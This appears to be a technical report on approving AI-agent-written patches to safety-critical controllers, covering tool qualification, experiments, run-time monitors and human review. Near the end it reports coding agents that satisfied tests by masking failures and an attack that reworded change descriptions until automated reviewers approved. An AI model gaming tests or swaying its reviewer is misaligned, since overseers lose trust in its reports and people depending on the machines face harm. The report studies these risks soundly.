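| Use of the agent | DO-178C, level A | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
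|---|---|---|
| It writes the patch, and people verify all of it | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification |
| It writes the patch, and nobody reviews the code | TQL-1 | Probably TCL3 |
| It reviews the patch instead of a person | TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on the later tests |
| It reviews the patch, and the company also runs fewer tests | TQL-4 | Probably TCL3 |

Aviation standards set much lower requirements for a tool that reviews code than for one that writes it, because a reviewing tool cannot insert an error. This makes sense for a program that checks one narrow property, but less so for a language model, which could need TQL-1, the strictest tool qualification level, as an author and only TQL-5, the least strict, as a reviewer of the same code.

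A company can claim TCL1 only if its checks would catch the errors the agent is likely to make. Rerunning tests that engineers wrote for the slow filter would not justify the claim. *AI in Safety-Critical Engineering*, from the American engineering consultancy LHP, advises companies to work out the level for each use of AI instead of assuming TCL1.

The FDA's rules have no such levels. Device makers must validate the software they use in their quality systems for its intended use, with effort that matches the risk.

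### Why an agent is hard to qualify

A conventional code generator translates diagrams into code by fixed rules, so the same diagram always produces the same code and engineers can test each rule. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers vary. A company can switch off this randomness, but a small change in the wording of the request may still change the answer.

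The vendor may also change the model. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) concludes that an AI code generator would need the strictest kind of qualification, and that the company would have to repeat this long, expensive process for each new version. A company could avoid the repetition by running a model on its own computers and never updating it, but it would then fall behind newer models.

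The lack of a specification is a harder problem. A qualification test checks a tool against a statement of what it should do. For a coding agent, that statement would be something like "writes correct code for any reasonable request", which nobody can turn into a complete set of tests.

The safety of patches is hard to establish statistically. A company would need about 3,000 patches without a dangerous error to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 contains one, and people would have to check every patch thoroughly to confirm that it had none. At 200 patches a year, this would take 15 years.

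It usually makes more sense to qualify the tools that check the agent's work than to qualify the agent itself. Validas recommends a similar division for machine learning, where the training tool can often stay at TCL1 but the tools used to judge whether a model is good enough need TCL3. For the patch, the company would qualify its test equipment and its code analyser, both of which have specifications.

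### Draft rules for AI tools

DO-330 and the current ISO 26262 both predate coding agents. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), does cover AI used to design and develop safety functions. According to Validas, it separates AI in the product (usage level A) from AI in development (B). At level B1 the AI's decisions take effect automatically, while at B2, which is less critical, the AI assists engineers. A patch that an agent proposes is arguably B2 while an engineer decides whether to adopt it, and would become B1 if the agent's code went straight into a release.

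ISO/IEC 22440 will set requirements, unlike the technical report it is planned to succeed, which only gives information. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page for Part 1, includes AI that designs, develops or verifies safety functions in that part's scope. Workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, the part a company with a coding agent needs most.

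The slides list the standard as a draft. The comment period for Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project page. Until the standard is published, companies can use the draft as advice but cannot claim to comply with it.

A draft amendment to the European railway software standard, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, adds guidance on generative AI but no new requirements. It clarifies that the standard's table of design techniques, which includes AI, covers functions that run on the railway and does not directly apply to tools that produce source code. It also advises companies to record the version of any model a tool relies on and to consider keeping a local copy in case the vendor discontinues the tool.

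Oscar Slotosch, a co-founder of Validas, would give AI a much larger role. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes an ISO 26262 toolchain in which AI tools design the architecture, write the code and tests, and do the reviews. To leave very few human interventions, Slotosch classifies every AI tool and adds conventional checks such as static analysis (examining code without running it) and code coverage. Slotosch acknowledges that the concept is mainly theoretical and lacks practical experience.

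These two conventional checks would not catch the main danger of the twelve-line patch, which is that the brakes might respond to a rippled road as if the car were skidding. Coverage does not depend on the value of *a*, and a static analyser detects faults such as misused memory. Somebody still has to judge whether the requirement and the tests suit the car.

LHP, by contrast, would keep AI out of verification unless the company has independently qualified that activity, and it thinks assessors are right to reject AI-written tests as verification of AI-written code. This rule is sound if the tests would replace ones written by people, but it is too strict if they are additional, since an extra test can find a fault regardless of who wrote the test.

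### Experiments on AI-written control code

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a small language model write adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Software checked the structure of the C++ code, compiled it, analysed it against rules that included MISRA's (a widely used set for avoiding error-prone features of C and C++), and ran unit tests, which test one piece of code at a time. After each failure, the model tried again. Kirchner and Knoll withheld the details of failed unit tests so that the model could not tailor its code to them.

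Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass all the checks. Structure and compilation took 2 each, the code analysis 4.3 and the unit tests 8. In a driving simulator, all three versions of the code then stayed about 10 metres behind a car that moved unpredictably, and never braked harder than the limit of 5 metres per second squared.

The experiment covered only one function and did not use a real car. It also depended on requirements that people had written, including a minimum gap that grows with speed. Without that requirement, a model could have passed every check with code that kept a car 10 metres behind another at 100 kilometres an hour, a distance the car covers in 0.36 seconds.

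Two larger experiments tested AI-written code for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run conveyors, lifts and grippers. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the code to simulated equipment and covered 100 tasks, in 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 per cent of the easy cases but only 25 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. On hard tasks that involved positioning machinery, the code broke a safety rule in 65 per cent of the cases that ran.

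In one typical failure, a program commanded a gripper to close, waited for a fixed time and then raised the lift. If the gripper closed slowly but within its permitted range, the lift rose without the workpiece. The commands were in the right order, so a reviewer could easily have approved them. The models had one attempt each, without tools or feedback, and newer agents that can run tests would probably do better. However, four existing methods that add automatic checking to GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve its results.

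*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated programs with reference versions on 301 tasks. In each scan, controllers of this kind read the inputs, calculate and update the outputs. Across eight models and four methods, 84 per cent of the programs compiled, but only 72 per cent gave the right outputs after every scan. The failures included arithmetic and timing errors, and outputs updated in the wrong order.

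Many of the errors were brief, so checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs, and checking after every fifth scan would have missed 34. When writing code directly, the models were also less accurate on longer tasks, with 87 per cent of programs correct when the reference version had at most 20 lines and 49 per cent when it had more than 80. The twelve-line patch is at the easy end of this range, but it also has to work with all the code around it.

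Coding rules are easier to enforce than correct behaviour. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) checked chatbots' code against MISRA C++ and, according to a summary by Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues in *Generation and Verification* (2026), found that none produced compliant code by default. Yet the small model in the cruise control experiment produced code that passed its code analyser's checks after about four attempts.

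Zinovyeva and colleagues built a coding assistant with the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO and tested it on 822 functions from production software. The generated C code broke fewer rules than the engineers' own code. The researchers attribute this to the kind of code their simple pattern checkers score well, and do not claim that the generated code was better. A release manager should be equally cautious about a vendor's score for clean code.

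### Whether a second model is a second check

Suppose one model writes the patch, tests it and reviews it. If the tests and the review each miss 10 per cent of dangerous errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the errors get past both. For two checks that each miss a fraction p, with a correlation ρ between their misses, the fraction that gets past both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

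The share of errors that get through is 5.5 per cent with a correlation of 0.5 and 10 per cent with a correlation of 1, when the second check adds nothing.

Tests count as a separate check only if they are based on the requirement, not the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), tests that models generated after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14 per cent, significantly lower than that of tests generated independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only about 3 per cent of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug. The models tended to treat whatever the code did as correct.

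Writing tests before the code helps. Chen and colleagues had a model write tests in a separate session, then used them to choose among several candidate programs. Together with automatic repair of compilation errors, this raised the share of correct programs from 75 to 83 per cent. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI-written tests caught at most about 30 per cent of faults, even when the models had inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the correct behaviour.

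A company might use different models to write and check code, hoping that they make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested the same idea with people in 1986. They asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 versions on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, against about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to ambiguous or especially difficult parts of the specification.

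Redundancy still helped. On average, a single version failed on 387 cases, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131, about a third as many. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But the study's failure rates imply that if the versions had failed independently, voting would have removed nearly all the failures, and an average group would have failed only about once in three million cases.

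*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. That gain was 44 per cent of what voting would have achieved if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, the share of the possible gain fell below 30 per cent. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

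Some researchers doubt that such results show any dependence between models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree unusually often simply because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which is more informative.

The objection helps explain the overlap but should give an approver little reassurance. Suppose two models never fail on 90 per cent of inputs and each fail half the time on the other 10 per cent. Each fails on 5 per cent of inputs overall. Even if their failures on any given input are independent, both fail on 2.5 per cent of inputs, ten times the 0.25 per cent that simple multiplication suggests. If the reviewer is likely to overlook the same gust that the author's code can't handle, the passengers are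 in the same danger whether or not the models influenced each other.

Using more models also does not help if they all work from the same wrong requirement. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which an AI workflow wrote both a program for handing a workpiece to a receiver and the properties to check it against. The program passed the check, but the machine waited forever because the code and the properties both required confirmation of receipt before release, while the equipment could confirm receipt only after release. A filter requirement that left out vibration could mislead an author, a tester and a reviewer in the same way.

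Finally, the author must not be able to talk the reviewer into approving a change. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite research in which the description of a change systematically swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who kept rewording the description, trying each version on a private copy of the review system, succeeded in every case tested. An AI agent's clear explanation of its own patch could have a similar effect even if the agent did not intend to sway the reviewer. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also catalogues cases in which AI agents satisfied tests without doing the task, for instance by masking a failure instead of correcting the bug.

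AUMOVIO's assistant deals with part of this problem by letting developers, rather than the agent, decide when to run the checking tool, which they can use on any code. In a two-week trial with nine developers, it was the most used of the three tools. The checks are less independent of the agent than the decision to run them, though, because the assistant gives the generating model the same rules that the checker applies.

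A second model is therefore worth using as an extra test, preferably one from another vendor, run in a new session and given the requirement but not the author's explanation. It should not replace the second person, and under ISO 26262 it cannot supply the higher degrees of independence. DO-178C allows a tool to do the independent verifier's work if it achieves an equivalent result, but the measurements so far give an applicant little evidence of equivalence.

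### The record an assessor needs

To judge whether the checks were separate, an assessor needs to know how the agent produced the code. LHP recommends recording the prompt, the model and its version, the inputs, the output and the name of the human reviewer at the time of generation. For the patch, it would also help to record discarded attempts and the information available to the testing session.

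| Record | What an assessor can find out |
|---|---|
| Prompt and requirement | Whether the agent worked from an approved requirement |
| Model, version and settings | Whether the model changed after the company assessed its use |
| Files and field data the agent read | Whether it saw data reserved for the final test |
| Output and discarded attempts | Whether the patch was the luckiest of a hundred candidates |
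| Inputs to the testing and reviewing sessions | Whether they saw the code or the agent's explanation |
| Later edits, and the engineer who adopted the code | Who answers for each line |

At AUMOVIO, comments in the code cite requirement numbers, and the AI assistant looks up the full text of the requirement before writing a function. A model can easily copy or invent a requirement number, so the human reviewer should check that the code meets the cited requirement.

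LHP also wants a later auditor to be able to repeat the code generation. This may be impossible if the vendor has retired the model, and even the same model may produce different code. Repeatability matters less than LHP suggests, because a human programmer's process can't be repeated exactly either, and the company can still retest the twelve lines. But it cannot later recover what the agent had read or who checked its work, so it should treat a change of model as a configuration change and record it before the new model writes anything.

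If the record for a twelve-line patch is missing, the easiest remedy may be to discard the code and have an engineer who has not seen it write a replacement from the requirement.

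## Fixed safety limits around a changing controller

Approval can apply to each version of the software, to a rule for producing versions, or to a fixed safety limit on the machine. A small, separately verified program called a run-time monitor checks the machine's behavior and switches control to a simple backup whenever the main controller brings the machine too close to that limit. If the monitor and the backup are good enough, it may not matter who wrote the main controller or how often it changes. This would help most with controllers that adjust themselves continuously or generate code at run time, because nobody can inspect each version before it runs.

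### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems safely while they run, so software changes were the purpose from the start. An inner controller does the job well, but nobody has fully verified it. A backup may do the job badly but is simple enough to verify. The monitor chooses between them in a repeating cycle:

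1. The inner controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where that command could take the machine before the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.
5. The monitor returns control once the machine has settled well inside the boundary.

The third step is difficult because a machine can be within its limits and already unable to avoid breaking them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has broken no limit because it hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time. The switching boundary must therefore enclose only recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely.

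When several quantities matter at once, engineers can look for a combined measure, similar to energy, that the backup always reduces. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes an ellipsoidal boundary based on such a measure. A machine that starts inside it stays inside while the backup is in control. Because the monitor cannot react between checks, engineers commonly shrink the boundary by the furthest the machine could move in that time, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains.

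A simple boundary is quick to check but may exclude many recoverable states, so the backup interrupts more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off between caution and computing time, which matters on the small processors that many controllers use.

### A braking example

Suppose a driverless shuttle approaches a wall at speed v. The backup brakes at b, and a delay τ passes before the brakes work. In the worst case, the inner controller accelerates at c throughout the delay. The shuttle then needs a distance of

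D = vτ + ½cτ² + (v + cτ)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed.

In this example, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, so the longest delay before braking, τ, is 0.3 seconds. The motor can accelerate the shuttle at 3 metres per second squared, and the brakes can slow it at 6 on a dry road and 4 on a wet one.

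| Speed | Boundary on a dry road | Boundary on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 13.0 m | 18.0 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 42.5 m | 60.7 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 88.7 m | 128.5 m |

At 20 metres a second on a dry road, the monitor lets the shuttle continue when it is 43 metres from the wall. At the next check the shuttle is 41 metres away, and the monitor applies the brakes. Even if the motor accelerates the shuttle until the brakes respond, it stops about 1.6 metres short of the wall.

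The calculation does not depend on how the inner controller chooses its commands, so that controller could be a neural network or code that an AI agent has just written.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned this design into a standard, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for uncrewed aircraft but may also suit parts of crewed ones. It adds a component that checks sensor data before the monitor uses it.

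The standard distinguishes the outer bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from the threshold at which the monitor acts. If the aircraft crosses an outer bound, the protection has failed. The designer must measure every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts during switching, and detect failures in the protective components. The designer must also work out where the monitor can detect trouble and where a backup can deal with it. The aircraft may use the system only where the monitor and the backup can both do this.

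Nagarajan and colleagues, who include an FAA software specialist, explain that the monitor and backup protecting a function need the same assurance level that the function itself would need. If a fault in the function could be catastrophic, the monitor and backup must meet level A, with all its objectives and independent checks. The company saves work only if these parts are much simpler than the controller they guard, or change much less often.

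The inner controller can be a person. ASTM's main example is the ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which treats the pilot as the unverified part. In May 2016, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

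### NASA's neural-network F-15

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that adjusted the flight controls as they learned, to help pilots fly a damaged aircraft. Engineers simulated the damage, for example by freezing one side of the horizontal tail. The networks ran on a computer with no duplicate, so the main flight computers needed a way to reject a sudden extreme command and return to the conventional controls.

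The first monitor disconnected the networks when a measurement such as acceleration passed a limit. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how engineers tested it with an extreme pitch command. The monitor tripped at 6 g and the backup took over correctly, but too late to stop the aircraft's momentum from carrying it to about 10.5 g.

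The engineers then built a "floating limiter", which monitored the networks' commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It kept a slowly moving window around the current command. The networks could make rapid changes within the window, but if a command kept pushing against one edge, the limiter disconnected them within a quarter of a second. This held the peak to about 2.3 g.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that in flight the limiter caused no unnecessary disconnections during normal flying and a few during aggressive manoeuvres. The limiter could stop a violent command, but it did not stop the networks from making the aircraft harder to fly. With part of the tail frozen, the networks made the aircraft more prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections sustain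 or increase the swings they are meant to stop. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, later reported little or no benefit from the networks for simulated failures of control surfaces.

### AI agents in the X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, is the clearest example of software that changes quickly within fixed safety limits. Its "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, they disconnect the experimental controller, steady the aircraft and give control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force left the trips unchanged when it installed machine-learning agents in late 2022, according to The Air Current.

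*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In 2023, the AI fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. Kohler does not report how often the automatic trips disconnected it, which would better measure how much the AI depended on their protection.

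The trials have continued with an agent that evades missiles, described in The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). In April 2026, other agents used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in the same month, the Test Pilot School installed an agent from an outside developer and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set.

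These flights show that a team can change an inner controller quickly without losing the aircraft, at least with a trained pilot ready to take over. There have been far too few flights to show that failures would be as rare as airliners require, and an insulin pump has no safety pilot. Researchers have also flown a controller that learns in flight on a Cessna Citation business jet. Their paper, *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024), states that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in US airspace.

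### The argument for changing the inner controller freely

The safety proof for the shuttle covers every command its motor and brakes can carry out. A new version of the inner controller can only choose different commands from the same range, so the proof still holds. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't need to repeat the safety verification when the inner controller changes. Similarly, one benefit ASTM lists for its standard is that systems can be upgraded after certification with few changes to the approval.

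If this argument works, an approver can examine the monitor, the backup and the boundary once. An AI agent could then raise *a* from 0.2 to 0.5, and later rewrite the whole filter, without a new safety approval. However, the argument depends on several assumptions that hold much better for some machines than for others.

### Dangers that a limit cannot capture

The monitor must be able to measure the hazard, or calculate it from measurements, while there is still time to act. Distance to a wall meets this requirement, but stress inside an aircraft's structure is harder to monitor. NASA tried to run a model of the F-15's structural loads as a monitor, but the model needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben and colleagues concluded that it would also have been too inaccurate.

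Insulin is harder still because the harm appears long after the command. Suppose one unit eventually lowers a wearer's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, and a faulty controller gives 2 units when glucose is steady at 130. Unless the wearer eats, glucose will fall to 30, which can be fatal. If a third of the effect has appeared after an hour, the sensor reads 97, and a monitor that checks only for low glucose does not act. By the time it stops the pump, the insulin is already in the body. The iLet's cap of 3 units per automatic correction would also allow this dose.

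A better monitor would calculate how far glucose could still fall, much as the shuttle's monitor calculates its stopping distance. It would track insulin that has not yet acted and refuse any dose that could take glucose below 70. At 130, it would allow 1.2 units in total. But this limit relies on an estimate of the wearer's response to insulin, and exercise can change that response. If one unit lowers glucose by 75 after exercise, the permitted 1.2 units take the wearer to 40. The maker could set a more cautious limit, but the pump would then leave glucose too high on ordinary days.

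### Sensors and backups that may fail

A monitor can be only as reliable as its sensors. If the shuttle's rangefinder reads 5 per cent too long, the monitor acts about 2 metres late. ASTM requires checks that readings are in range and consistent with one another and with the physics of the machine, but a small error can pass all these checks. One faulty sensor can also make an automatic function act when it should not, as the 737 MAX crashes showed.

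Extra copies of the same sensor and software may share a fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the Simplex design from control to perception, points out that learned components are especially prone to shared faults. This is a reason to use different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

The backup must also work from every state in which it could take control. If engineers set the shuttle's boundary for a dry road and the road is wet, the calculation shows the shuttle stopping in time, but in the worst case it hits the wall at about 43 kilometres an hour. A correct boundary can also become wrong over time. Nguyen and colleagues list wear and sensor drift among the changes robots undergo after deployment, and worn brakes have the same effect as a wet road.

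Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the required advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation. In a case study, their method prevented collisions among groups of F-16s even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands. But the method still has to predict how the machine will move, so a wrong estimate of the brakes would make its predictions wrong too.

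The old filter is the obvious backup for the twelve-line patch. It would have to run continuously alongside the new one in the flight control computer, because switching to an estimate from ten minutes ago would jolt the controls. Engineers would also have to show that the old controller could damp a vibration that the patched one had already started.

### When the monitor acts too often

Switching rapidly between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore has the backup keep control until the machine has settled. A monitor that interrupts too readily is also dangerous, because an emergency stop that keeps a shuttle from hitting a wall may injure a standing passenger or surprise the driver behind.

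How often the backup activates also matters because no backup is perfect. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 activations. If it activates once every 1,000 hours, the inner controller and backup together fail about once in 10 million hours. If an update to the inner controller makes the backup activate every hour, they fail about once in 10,000 hours, even though nobody has changed the monitor or the backup.

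The most serious weakness in the argument for letting the inner controller change freely is that the controller's quality still affects safety. ASTM and Hobbs et al. both warn against using the fixed protection as a substitute for a sound design. A manufacturer should set in advance a maximum rate at which the protection may activate, test each new version of the controller against that rate, and withdraw any version that exceeds it in service.

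### Updates that reach the monitor

An update can weaken the monitor without editing its code. If the brake controller's monitor takes its wheel speeds from the filter that the patch changes, the patch also changes what the monitor detects. The monitor therefore needs its own filter, and the boundary must allow for that filter's delay. The monitor also needs protected memory and guaranteed processing time, so a fault in the inner controller cannot corrupt or slow it.

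An update can also break an assumption in the safety proof. Suppose new motor software lets the shuttle accelerate at 5 metres per second squared instead of 3. The boundary at 20 metres a second should then move from 42.5 to 44.7 metres. If the boundary stays at 42.5 metres, the shuttle can hit the wall at about 19 kilometres an hour on a dry road. A limit on the motor that the inner controller's software cannot change would prevent this.

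Sometimes an update changes the backup itself. The shuttle's monitor relies on the brakes, so it can't protect against a bad patch to their antilock filter, however carefully engineers designed the boundary. The manufacturer must approve that patch as a change to the safety system, even if an identical filter elsewhere in the shuttle could be updated every night without this approval.

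## Where human approval should sit

A company that lets an AI agent propose changes to a controller can require a human decision at five points: on each change, on each release, on the plan and acceptance criteria for future changes, on the specification and safety limits, and on withdrawal after deployment. Most safety rules combine several of these. The decisions differ in how often they come up and how much the person making them can know.

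| Point of decision | What the person decides | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change | Whether these lines are correct and worth having | Up to dozens of times a week | Reviewers run out of time |
| Each release | Whether the combined version is safe to ship | A few times a year | A small change gets little attention in a large package |
| Plan and acceptance criteria | Which changes may follow, and what they must pass | Once, then at each revision | Nobody foresees every danger |
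| Specification and safety limits | What the controller must do and must never do | Rarely | A limit protects only against the dangers it covers |
| Withdrawal | Whether to take a version out of use | When reports suggest harm | Somebody may already be hurt |

### The argument for approving every change

The argument for having a person approve every change has three premises:

1. Somebody must answer for each change.
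2. Whoever answers for it must be able to understand it and refuse it.
3. People can do both as fast as the changes arrive.

The first premise is hard to dispute for hardware that can injure people, because an AI agent cannot lose a licence or appear in court. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues for abolishing compulsory human review of most software, but would keep it for high-risk changes and for regulated code that a named person must answer for.

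The second premise requires approvers to be independent as well as knowledgeable. An expert who cannot refuse a change without risk to themselves adds little protection, and some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

The third premise depends on numbers. Suppose an agent makes 50 proposals a week, each 150 lines long, and a careful reviewer reads 150 lines an hour. One reviewer would need 50 hours to read them all, and two independent reviewers would need 100 hours between them. Monperrus cites research showing that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working time on review, which is four to six hours of a 40-hour week. At that rate, the company would need 17 to 25 engineers to review each of one agent's proposals twice.

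Reading is also only part of the work. Two reviewers could read 50 twelve-line patches in a total of eight hours, but each patch might need its own impact analysis and a test on a real machine, so the number of proposals matters more than their length. The company can control that number because it does not have to consider everything an agent suggests. If automatic checks and a change control board discard 45 of the 50 longer proposals, the reading falls from 100 hours to 10.

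AI suggestions can also slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written patches. Engineers said they felt compelled to vet each patch before accepting the change. Meta removed the delay by showing the patches to code authors and collapsing them for reviewers.

### How well reviewers find defects

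Reviewers with enough time still miss defects, especially when the tests pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks missed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

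Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, or they may have needed it to make the repair. Either way, a release manager should put little weight on how confident a reviewer feels.

Suppose one proposal in 100 contains a dangerous defect that the tests miss. An agent that makes 50 proposals a week will produce 26 of these defects a year. If two reviewers each catch 39 per cent, and their misses are unrelated, about ten defects a year still get through. Professional verifiers should do better than volunteers in a laboratory, but a second reviewer may add less than this calculation suggests. *SeRe* (2026) cites a study of 3,126 open-source projects in which thorough reviews were associated with fewer security vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little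 difference.

Feedback may help people fix more hidden defects. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent after participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, though practice could explain some of the increase. A company could give its own reviewers similar feedback by planting known defects in copies of its code that nobody can release.

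People also understand code better if they wrote it themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java method unaided and another with a chatbot, then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11 per cent more errors in the code they had written unaided, and finished the search 20 per cent faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

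Nobody at the company wrote any of the twelve-line patch, so it is unfamiliar code to everybody there, including the engineer who adopts it.

Reviewers may check less as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last, while the number of comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the trust, and the study did not measure the code's quality. But a reviewer who checks less is also less likely to notice if the agent gets worse. Tan draws a similar lesson from partly automated cars, where the person monitoring the system becomes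 less vigilant as the automation improves.

An author's seniority can also bias reviewers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. They rated code higher when the label named a principal engineer instead of a junior one, but a note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. If a senior engineer adopts the agent's patch, the company should therefore consider hiding that engineer's name from the verifier.

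An AI-written review can narrow what a person looks for, a form of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems. Those who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89 per cent of its points and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found a median of half the planted problems, the same as developers working alone, and saved no time. The researchers suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. Models have improved greatly since then, but that order still makes sense because it keeps the two reviews separate.

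*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a mistake accepted early can affect every later stage. If an agent links a change to the wrong problem and the change's author doesn't notice, the system may choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise. For example, a filter patch labelled as a performance improvement might never reach the specialist in airframe vibration.

AI reviewers are now worth running on every change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 open-source changes with bugs that people had confirmed. The best agent identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs within its top five comments, up from 47.7 per cent for a model five months older. The agents did worse on complex changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant code. They also performed up to 25.5 per cent worse on one company's private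 code, where reviewers more often needed to know the project. Most controller software is private and depends heavily on the machine around it. The benchmark also contains only bugs that people eventually found, so it cannot measure what both people and agents miss.

### Whether an uninformed signature adds any safety

Monperrus argues that a person who reviews an agent's code soon starts approving it without real scrutiny, because the code looks correct, the tests pass, and checking it properly would take too long. As agents get faster, the queue grows and each review gets shorter. Approving code without understanding it shifts the blame for an accident to the reviewer without preventing it. It may even reduce safety if other people become less careful because they think somebody has checked.

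The evidence supports much of this objection, but Monperrus's alternative also has weaknesses. He proposes that several independent agents review each change and that people step in when the agents are uncertain or the risk is high. He acknowledges that a language model may silently approve a change where a doubtful human would speak up, so the agents may not request human review when they need it. His main remedy is requiring several agents to agree. But in the experiment he ran with Ron and Baudry, programs by different AI agents failed together almost four times as often as expected by chance.

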